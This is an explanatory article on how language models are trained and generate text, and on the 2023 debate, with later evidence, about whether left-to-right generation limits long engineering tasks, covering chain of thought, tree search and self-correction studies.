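# Single-pass text generation and iterative work in language models: does the difference limit long engineering tasks?

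## How language models are trained and how they produce text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on enormous collections of prose and code, mostly from the web. The trained model generates new text by extending a prompt one piece at a time. Chatbots and coding agents both run on such models. A coding agent gives the model access to a software project, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it.

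Software engineers rarely write a program straight through from start to finish. They plan, try something, run it and go back to revise. In 2023, critics argued that a model built to continue text could not complete a long project because such projects require this kind of iteration, and researchers have disputed the point since. The dispute depends on some details of how models are trained and how they generate text.

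### Tokens and the forward pass

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token each, while a twelve-word German title in the same textbook is split into 27. In program code, brackets, line breaks and fragments of names are tokens too.

A model's context is the text it has to work from, and its context window is the most tokens that one call to the model can handle. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) points out that the window has to hold both the model's input and its output.

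A forward pass is one run of the network over the context. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, sends these lists through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which it then converts into a probability. In a toy example with a vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin continue "So long and thanks for" with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. In the transformer, the most widely used design, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A standard transformer uses the same number of layers to predict a comma as to predict a token that the rest of a program depends on.

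### The training loss

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the tokens that really occur in existing text. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. Only the probability of the true next token counts. If the text above goes on with "all", that position adds −log 0.44, or about 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it goes on with "that", it adds 2.53. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that bring the total down. (Textbooks often divide the sum by $T$ to get an average per token.)

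Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game that Claude Shannon used around 1950, in which one player guesses a hidden text from left to right. After a wrong guess, the other player reveals the right answer, so the next guess starts from the true text. In pretraining, the model likewise gets the true tokens as context for each prediction, whichever tokens it favoured earlier. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the whole text is available from the start and a single forward pass can score every position at once. The University of Chicago's *Pretraining and Fine-tuning* lecture contrasts this parallel training with sequential generation, in which each token has to wait for the one before it.

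### One token at a time

To generate text, a program runs a forward pass over the prompt, picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token. The program usually picks each token by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. In the toy example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

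The model cannot delete a token in this loop, but it can correct earlier text in later text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists the inability to revise earlier decisions among the method's main weaknesses, which is accurate for tokens but too strong for content. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which the model proposes one continuation, then writes "Wait, perhaps in the original" and considers another. The first proposal stays in the context, but the final answer does not have to follow it. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought, have room for many such corrections.

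*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) warns against conflating two processes that are both called next-token prediction. In teacher forcing, the model is trained to predict each token from a context that is always correct. In generation, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Either process could cause a model to fail at long texts, and the remedies would differ.

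They also set out the best general defence of working from left to right, which is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The chain rule holds for any distribution over texts, including texts whose opening depends on their ending. An exact next-token predictor would give each possible first line the correct probability, accounting for all the ways the text could continue. Generating text from left to right is therefore not a limitation in principle. The chain rule does not establish whether training a network of limited size on real text produces a predictor close to exact.

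### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages, the first of which is pretraining. The second, instruction tuning, uses pairs of an instruction and a good response. The loss is the same sum of log probabilities but counts only the response tokens, as the formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show. In the third stage, preference alignment, people or other models mark one of two responses as better, and training shifts probability towards it.

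The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model receives a question $q$ and produces a complete response $o$ of its own. A program compares the response with the known answer $a$ and returns a reward $r$, typically 1 or 0. Training then maximises the average reward, which Dong and colleagues write as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

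with $D$ for the collection of questions and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. The important part is the subscript $o \sim \pi_\theta$. In pretraining the text existed beforehand and supplies a right answer at every position. Here the model has produced the text, and in the simplest version one score covers the whole attempt. A response that goes wrong halfway, corrects itself and ends on the right answer earns the full reward. Teacher forcing on that same response would train the model to reproduce the wrong turn along with the correction.

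The two kinds of training overlap somewhat. Dong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. Their model wrote out reasoning before predicting a token and earned a reward if the prediction matched the real text. On the hardest tokens in a held-out set of competition mathematics, its accuracy reached 23.75%. The starting model's accuracy was 20.43% when it predicted directly and 1.41% when it had to reason first.

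Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but not the loop that generates text. After the fourth stage of training, the model still produces one token, appends it to the text and then produces the next.

### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

A language model by itself answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop to call it repeatedly, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, supplies both. The model and its scaffold together make an agent.

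The model acts through tool calls, which are pieces of output in an agreed format that request an action, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. The scaffold carries out the action, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, this repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the task to the final message.

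A short rollout in Jurafsky and Martin shows how the loop lets a model correct a search term using information from outside the model. The question concerns a media program called Front Row. The model requests a search for "Front Row", which finds no such page but returns similar titles. The model then requests "Front Row (software)", gets the right page and answers correctly.

Many writers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms. Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape the model's behaviour, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, though it acknowledges that usage is inconsistent. The distinction matters to people who build training systems but is much less important to the question of long tasks.

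A verifier is a test, another program, a second model or a person that decides whether an output is correct. Software is unusually well suited to automatic verification because it can be run. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents try to fix reported bugs from real Python projects. According to Anthropic, a solution is accepted only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. A verifier can supply the reward during training, give an agent feedback while it works, or grade the result afterwards. The tests used at each of these stages may differ, so an agent can pass all of its own tests and still fail the ones used for grading.

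### A program whose first lines depend on later ones

Suppose the task is a Python function that reads a file of orders and adds up what each customer spent in a given month. A finished version could look like this:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
from decimal import Decimal

def monthly_totals(path, month, delimiter=","):
    totals = defaultdict(Decimal)
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
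        for row in csv.DictReader(f, delimiter=delimiter):
            if row["date"].startswith(month):
                totals[row["customer"]] += Decimal(row["amount"])
    return totals
```

The third import is `Decimal`, which the body needs to add up money exactly, because Python's ordinary decimal-point numbers, called floats, are slightly inexact. The function's signature (the line that fixes its name and inputs) includes a `delimiter` argument because some of the order files separate their columns with semicolons.

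A developer with an editor and a test runner might not know at the start that floats will cause an error in the total or that some files use semicolons. She writes two imports, a signature with only `path` and `month`, and a body that uses floats. Her first test, in which one customer has orders of 0.10 and 0.20, fails because the function returns 0.30000000000000004. She goes back to the top, adds the third import and changes two lines of the body. A second test, on a file with semicolons, stops with an error because Python reads the whole header as one column and finds no column called "date". She adds `delimiter` to the signature, with a comma as its default so that existing calls keep working, and passes it on in the body.

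A model that writes the file in a single pass has to write the imports before the body. It may well include the third import, `Decimal`, because code that handles money often uses it and the prompt mentions orders, so a good predictor would give that import a higher probability. If the model omits the import and then needs `Decimal` for the addition, it can import it inside the function, which Python allows. It can also finish the function and write a second one with the same name below it, which replaces the first when the file runs. Both fixes work but leave a messier file than the developer's. The model could also draft the body in its reasoning first, then write the file with the right imports at the top.

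If the prompt does not mention the semicolons, the model cannot learn of them from the text so far, and more foresight would not help. Somebody has to open the file or run the code. In a single pass, the model commits to early lines before working out the later ones, and it also gets no information from the world along the way. These two handicaps are easy to confuse, but they are separate, since drafting in advance helps with the first and does little for the second.

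With a scaffold, the same model can revise its work through tool calls. For example, it can write the first version of a program to disk with one call and run the tests with another. The scaffold appends the error message to the context, and the model replaces the faulty lines with a third call. The model still generates every token from left to right. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so the transcript only grows, but the agent can edit any part of the file on disk.

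### Long engineering tasks

That function would take a developer perhaps 15 minutes. A long engineering task, such as moving a company's billing system to a new database or writing a compiler, takes a skilled person several hours to several weeks. It involves many decisions that depend on one another, and the engineer can get feedback by running the code at every stage.

Such work is hard because later parts depend on earlier decisions, not just because there is a lot of it. A hundred and fifty independent functions like the one above would fill a working week, but an agent could write them one by one. In the billing system, the table layout chosen on the first day determines how hundreds of later functions must be written, and a flaw in it may pass every test until someone tries to add refunds in the second week. Fixing it then means changing much of the later code. Anthropic says more generally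 that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns, since each step builds on a state that earlier steps have altered.

The context window is a further limit. Bolin writes that an agent can use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls on one request. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. In this case the scaffold does remove text from the context, and in bulk. When the flaw in the tables is discovered in the second week, the agent may have only a condensed record of why it chose them.

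## The 2023 argument that models learn finished work and not the work process

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created the word processor that became Google Docs, argued in a 2023 essay, *Process vs. Product*, that models learn finished work and not the work process. He was assessing how far GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was from human-level general intelligence, and he concluded that language models were not on the main path to it. Two AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, were reaching similar conclusions through different arguments.

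### Books without the editing, code without the debugging

Newman starts by arguing that a next-word predictor needs trillions of training examples, which existing text provides, but that most of this text is finished work. The Sherlock Holmes stories don't record how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working code doesn't show the debugging that made it work.

A model can learn the capital of France or the structure of an English sentence from finished text. Newman argues that finished text is not enough for learning long multiplication, because schools teach children the procedure and don't expect them to infer it from solved examples. GPT-4 failed all ten times he asked it to multiply 3523 by 5573. He admits that the test is a bit unfair, since the tokens a model reads do not line up with the digits of a number.

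His point about the training loss is weaker. He writes that training weights every word equally, so if the true sentence is "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" count as equally good. Training does count every position alike, but the loss is much larger when the model gives the true word a very low probability than when it splits its probability between two plausible words. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss at that word. A model that gives "of" only 0.5, because "city" is also likely, adds 0.7. A milder version of his point is still true, since most words in a text test grammar and style, and few test reasoning.

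The essay then compares the steps that models and people take as they work. A model's only step is to add a word to the end of its text. Someone writing a textbook may realise in the middle of a chapter that the next concept depends on one scheduled for later, and then revise the outline. She may also look something up or change an earlier example. A programmer chasing a bug forms hypotheses about its cause, adds code that prints more information, and switches between approaches as clues turn up.

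One popular reply was to have the model split a task into steps and then run the model separately on each one. Newman doubted that this would help much. It is usually impossible to list the steps of a deep task in advance, because problems surface midway and call for a different subtask. Each step also needs a lot of context. The prompt for one textbook chapter would have to list the concepts introduced in earlier chapters, the ideas later chapters rely on, the style rules, and what to do if the plan turned out to be wrong. Such instructions are rare in ordinary writing, so he expected models to follow them poorly. He thought this was why Auto-GPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, had found few practical uses.

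The remaining option was to change the training, and Newman saw two sources of data on the work process. Developers could record people at work, as Google had done when it trained a coding tool on programmers' successive edits. But a log of edits leaves out the five minutes a programmer spends thinking, and a model that imitates people is limited to human skill. The other source was the model's own attempts, from which it could learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way after it had studied 30 million human moves. In Go, the result of the game shows which moves to encourage, but Newman could not see what would do the same for a novel. For code, he asked where enough tasks would come from and how anyone would score legibility and security as well as correctness. The feedback would also be sparse, perhaps one signal per task. He expected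 that developers would have to repeat the effort for each new skill.

He named three ways in which he might turn out to be wrong:

1. A major breakthrough lets models learn from small amounts of data, as people do, so that one could in effect take a computer science degree. Newman called this the wild card, but he thought it would take more than one breakthrough.
2. Models become powerful enough to talk themselves through a complex task step by step, perhaps with the help of relevant examples in training. He was fairly sceptical, and he thought they would still need training specific to the task, though maybe less of it.
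3. A model studies so many finished products that it can write a new textbook or find a better training algorithm by a deep kind of pattern matching. His intuition was that computational complexity made this unlikely.

Step-by-step reasoning got a serious test within about a year. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its 2024 announcement of the model o1, says reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one isn't working. If OpenAI's description of its own model is right, it partly supports Newman, since trial and error was one of his two remedies, but it also partly weakens his doubts about how soon it would work.

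### LeCun's formula

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, directed his argument at the way models generate text. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), an assessment of ChatGPT as a policy adviser, quotes him as declaring in a presentation that "autoregressive LLMs are doomed". ("Autoregressive" is the technical term for token-by-token generation.) The same assessment calls such models "forward-only" and suggests that this may explain some of their most glaring limitations. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give the argument in its familiar form. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

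$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. If the model repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001. The 1,000-token answer is then correct about 90% of the time, and the 10,000-token answer about 37% of the time. Repairing this fixed share of errors allows answers ten times as long at the same accuracy, but accuracy still declines exponentially with length.

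The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another and that the model never recovers from one. Dropping the second assumption changes the result most. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of transformers on problems with many steps, includes a version in which a correct state goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability at most $c$. Over long chains, the success rate then tends to at most

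$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}$$

In that proof, recovery happens by luck, when a faulty step applied to a wrong input happens to produce the right result, so $c$ would normally be tiny. A model that can find and fix its own errors has a larger $c$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $c$ is a steady 0.009, the probability of success settles at 90%, whether the task runs to 10,000 steps or a million. It stays there because the model can still fix an old error long after making it. An agent that can reopen any file is at least in a position to do that.

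Errors are not independent either, which can help or hurt. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of an answer more accurately and confidently after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones. The last digit does not depend on the others, so an early error makes a later one more likely. The result also means that the network's internal state differs after a right and a wrong beginning, and a model would need that difference to detect its mistake.

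*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches the harmful case, in which errors stay in the context and raise the error rate of later steps:

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the failure probability with a clean context and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ is the strength of the effect. The paper does not fit either number to data. If both were 0.001, the error rate at step 1,000 would be 2.7 times the rate at step 1. LeCun's 37% would not change, because his formula counts an answer as failed after its first error, and the context is clean until then. The effect matters once a model can repair errors, because it adds to the number the model has to repair.

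Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens differ in importance. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they replace the single error rate with two:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens. Splitting the tokens achieves little by itself. With 90 key tokens in 1,000, an error rate of 1% on those and 0.01% on the rest, the answer is again correct about 37% of the time. The gain comes from a further hypothesis, that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ or levels off. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. For software the hypothesis is doubtful, because a growing codebase keeps requiring new decisions about interfaces and data formats.

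Later versions of LeCun's argument make similar assumptions. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives an exponential fall in correct reasoning with length, but it assumes the error curve for convenience, and its formula for each step presupposes that the previous step was correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard of success, accepting any output within a set distance of a reference answer. This allows for several good answers, as programming does, but distance between texts is a poor measure for code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running.

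### Kambhampati's proposers and checkers

Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, and his group argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*). They also argue that the models are a useful source of candidate plans, as long as something else checks the plans.

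Kambhampati and colleagues draw their evidence from puzzles in the style of the International Planning Competition, where a plan is a list of permitted actions that must lead to a goal. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. On Blocks World, which requires stacking blocks in a given arrangement, GPT-4 solved roughly 35% of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59%. The group then renamed the objects and actions, which does not change the puzzle's logic or affect an ordinary planning program. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 renamed problems and Claude 3 Opus solved none. The group infers that the models were recalling something like a plan from their training text rather than working one out.

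On graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues think early enthusiasm about GPT-4's reasoning rested on anecdotes, and they cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Bubeck and colleagues on experiments with the model. That report also described planning failures.

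They give two reasons for expecting such failures. First, they argue that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. When asked whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements, which can take unlimited time to settle, it starts to answer as quickly as it would any other question. Second, they see no reason to expect useful criticism from a model trained on "correct data" without "corrections data". This is close to Newman's complaint that models see code and not debugging.

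The proposed remedy is a loop in which the model proposes a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again using their feedback. With a standard plan checker called VAL, the model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, another puzzle domain. In the disguised Blocks World it solved only about 10%. The checker guarantees that any plan the loop returns is valid under its model of the problem, but it can't help if the language model never proposes a good plan.

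Kambhampati and colleagues note in a footnote that automated programming already works in this way because it has no ready-made solver. A coding agent that runs tests after each edit uses the same kind of loop, but its checker is weaker because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, while VAL checks a whole plan against every rule of the puzzle. All the models in these experiments came out before o1, so the failure rates are for models without o1's kind of training.

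### Four separate claims

These critics agreed that language models were poorly suited to long, complex work, but for different reasons. Those reasons amount to four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: models see mostly finished work and do not learn the steps behind it | Records of work, or trial and error, help on long tasks much more than additional finished text | A model trained only on finished text that debugs and replans well |
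| Decoding: a model that writes left to right and cannot delete is stuck with its early mistakes | Success falls exponentially with length, and the ability to edit helps a lot | Models that routinely correct themselves later in the same output |
| Computation: the fixed amount of computation per token is too little for hard decisions | Errors cluster at hard decisions, even in short answers, and writing out intermediate steps helps | Correct answers to hard problems with no intermediate steps |
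| Lookahead: next-token prediction does not teach a model to prepare for what comes later | Early parts of a text do not fit later ones, even when the prompt contains everything needed | Internal plans for later words that shape the earlier ones |

Newman mainly makes the data claim, but his point that the next step is often not the next word is part of the decoding claim. LeCun's formula is purely a decoding claim. Kambhampati and colleagues combine the computation and data claims. The lookahead claim is only implicit in these early arguments, for example where Newman says that models struggle when a problem needs an extended process before the output begins. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalized it in 2024.

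Each claim suggests a different remedy. A scaffold that lets a model edit files immediately addresses much of the problem described by the decoding claim, but not the one described by the data claim, because a model trained on very little debugging may use the editor badly. Chain of thought gives a model more computation before it answers, room to correct itself, and a draft to refer back to, so better results from it would not by themselves show which claim was right.

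### Newman's view since 2023

By August 2025 Newman was less sure what the models lacked. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he wrote that something was missing from current AI but that he did not know what. He still held that large projects do not split into tidy parts, now also because an engineer who finishes one part understands the whole better, while a separate agent that loses its memory when its part is done passes none of that understanding on. He also returned to the problem of learning by trial and error. By his rough estimate, a model learns one bit from each task it attempts, which is workable when tasks take minutes but very slow when they take a month.

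Another post from that month, Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), grants that reasoning models can sustain a long train of thought with relatively few errors and often correct the ones they make, which concedes a good part of the decoding claim. Newman nevertheless thought that robust agents for the real world were years away. One of his examples was GPT-5 spending a week on Minesweeper without coming close to a win. He was more troubled that it kept playing than that it failed. The failure probably reflects poor vision as much as poor planning.

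Three months later, in *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) described programmers who had built elaborate tools around coding agents and reported enormous gains. He reconsidered his belief that full automation of software engineering was years off: "My confidence is shaken, but not yet broken." As far as he knew, all these projects were new and small, whereas most developers maintain large, old ones. He also expected agents to keep pursuing unworkable approaches and to miss subtle mistakes when reviewing their own work.

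Newman moved further from this argument in a 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, recorded around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. He said models were "roaring through software engineering" and that he found his scepticism harder to maintain, though he thought they were still perhaps five years from matching the full range of human ability. He almost never had to throw out an agent's work in his own projects, though by then he was mostly adding small features. He also discussed an old job, replacing the data storage and query engine beneath a security company's main product. He would now give agents much of the investigation, which had taken up a huge part of that project. He would not yet let them write the new engine's production code, but he wondered whether that would change in a year or two.

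## Reasoning, search and self-correction by prompting, 2022 to 2024

Newman acknowledged that he might be wrong if models could talk themselves through a complex task. Researchers had started testing that idea the year before his essay. They changed the prompt or the program that called the model, without changing the model's training. Some had the model write out its reasoning, while others had it explore several partial solutions or criticise and revise its own answers.

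### Writing out the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest of these methods. A typical prompt at the time contained a few solved examples, each a question followed by its answer. Wei and colleagues added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the answer explains that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

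Eight such examples were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with plain prompts. On problems that take only one step, the method improved accuracy very little or lowered it.

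To find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, with one dot for each character of the equation it needed. The dots gave the model extra forward passes, but accuracy was about the same as with plain prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

The dots seem to count against the computation claim, but the design of the transformer offers an explanation. A network with 80 layers can apply at most 80 layers of processing, one after another, before it predicts the next token. A row of dots lets it do more work side by side, but no result from the top layer gets back to the bottom, so the longest sequence is still 80 layers. A written "3" does carry a result back, because the network reads it as input and has all 80 layers available for the next step. (The models had also never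 been trained to make use of dots.)

### What written steps add in theory

Feng, Zhang and colleagues made this argument precise in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) for two school exercises: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps the set of possible numbers finite.

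For any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows only polynomially with the input, there is a problem size at which no transformer that has to answer immediately gets every answer right. With written steps, a transformer of constant width can produce the full solution to problems of any length, using five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The paper attributes this to each written step going back in as input, which makes the network's effective depth grow with the length of the solution.

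The impossibility result assumes that the network's numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the input length, which is realistic. It also assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Roughly, circuits of fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The second assumption is unproven, but most theorists expect it to hold.

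Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps a model needs. For an input of length $n$, their results are as follows:

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly some others |
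| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can, for example, track the order of five cups as someone swaps them. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps, so a short remark before the answer may add little on long inputs. Their positive results assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design, and they note that a polynomial number of forward passes probably takes too much computation to be practical.

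Later work supports this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that $T$ written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve anything a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like the one with the cups, especially for shallow networks. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The steps can also take place inside the network instead of in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer whose layers run in a loop can match deterministic chain-of-thought computations with the same number of iterations.

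The computation claim therefore holds for a model that must answer immediately, but is much weaker for one that can write before answering. Such a model can use more tokens on a harder problem, which counters the objection from Kambhampati's group that a system cannot be reasoning if it takes equal time on every token.

These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will produce one or that a real model will generate the right steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on the exercises and two further problems. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the problems. Newman's data claim predicts this, since the successful networks were trained on the steps.

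Real models often chose the wrong steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led one model to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46%, the reasoning was correct except for a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic error. The other 54% contained major errors in understanding or coherence.

### Tree of thoughts

A chain of thought follows one line of reasoning, so a bad first step spoils the rest unless the model corrects it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that calls a model many times to follow several lines of reasoning. Each step, which they call a "thought", can be an equation, a crossword entry or a paragraph-long plan, as long as it is small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and big enough to judge.

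The main version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the problem as the only partial solution.
2. Ask the model to propose next steps for every partial solution still in play.
3. Ask the model to rate each of the longer partial solutions that result.
4. Keep the best $b$ and drop the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then write an answer from the best one left.

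If $G(s)$ is the set of next steps proposed for a partial solution $s$, and $V(s)$ is its rating, round $t$ keeps

$$S_t=\underset{S\subseteq S'_t,\;|S|=b}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{s\in S}V(s), \qquad S'_t=\{[s,z] : s\in S_{t-1},\ z\in G(s)\}$$

This is a breadth-first search. Yao and colleagues also used a depth-first version, which follows the most promising line until it is finished or its rating falls too low, then backs up to an earlier choice and tries the next option.

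Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. Suppose the model proposes three first steps:

- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13
- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13

No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so a good rater marks the first as "impossible", and the program drops it and keeps the other two. In the next round, the second might lead to 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, and these can't make 24 either. It might also lead to 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The model should rate that pair "sure", because 4 × 6 = 24. The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

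Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every candidate three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They tested 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one answer | 7.3% | about 20 |
| Chain of thought, one answer | 4.0% | about 70 |
| Chain of thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% | about 6,700 |
| Plain prompt, up to 10 revisions, told when wrong | 27% | not reported |
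| Plain prompt, any of 100 answers right | 33% | 1,800 |
| Chain of thought, any of 100 answers right | 49% | 6,700 |
| Tree of thoughts, $b=5$ | 74% | 5,500 |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after their first equation, such as "4 + 9", which fits the decoding claim. But the comparison of 74% with 4% overstates the tree's advantage, because the tree generated about 80 times as many tokens as a single chain. The lead shrinks to 74% against 49% when the tree is compared with 100 chains and a checker that picks out any correct one.

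The tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search covered about 70 partial solutions per puzzle with four model calls each, or roughly 280 calls. The actual number of calls may be lower, because one call can propose several next steps.

Proposing good steps mattered more than rating them in this game. The search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed.

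In small crosswords, the depth-first search filled in 60% of the words correctly and finished 4 of 20 puzzles. Rating was the weak point, because GPT-4 sometimes rated a rare word as impossible and so cut off the correct solution. Without this pruning, the search performed worse overall but reached full solutions to three puzzles that the pruned search had missed.

### Revising an answer without outside help

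Two other methods from 2023 revise a complete answer. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it using the criticism. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that has failed at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both papers reported large improvements.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that such improvements often came from the set-up of the experiment. Reflexion and a similar method had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A model in this arrangement never gets the chance to spoil a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with that help and without it. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, on multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and on questions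 that combine several facts (HotpotQA):

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
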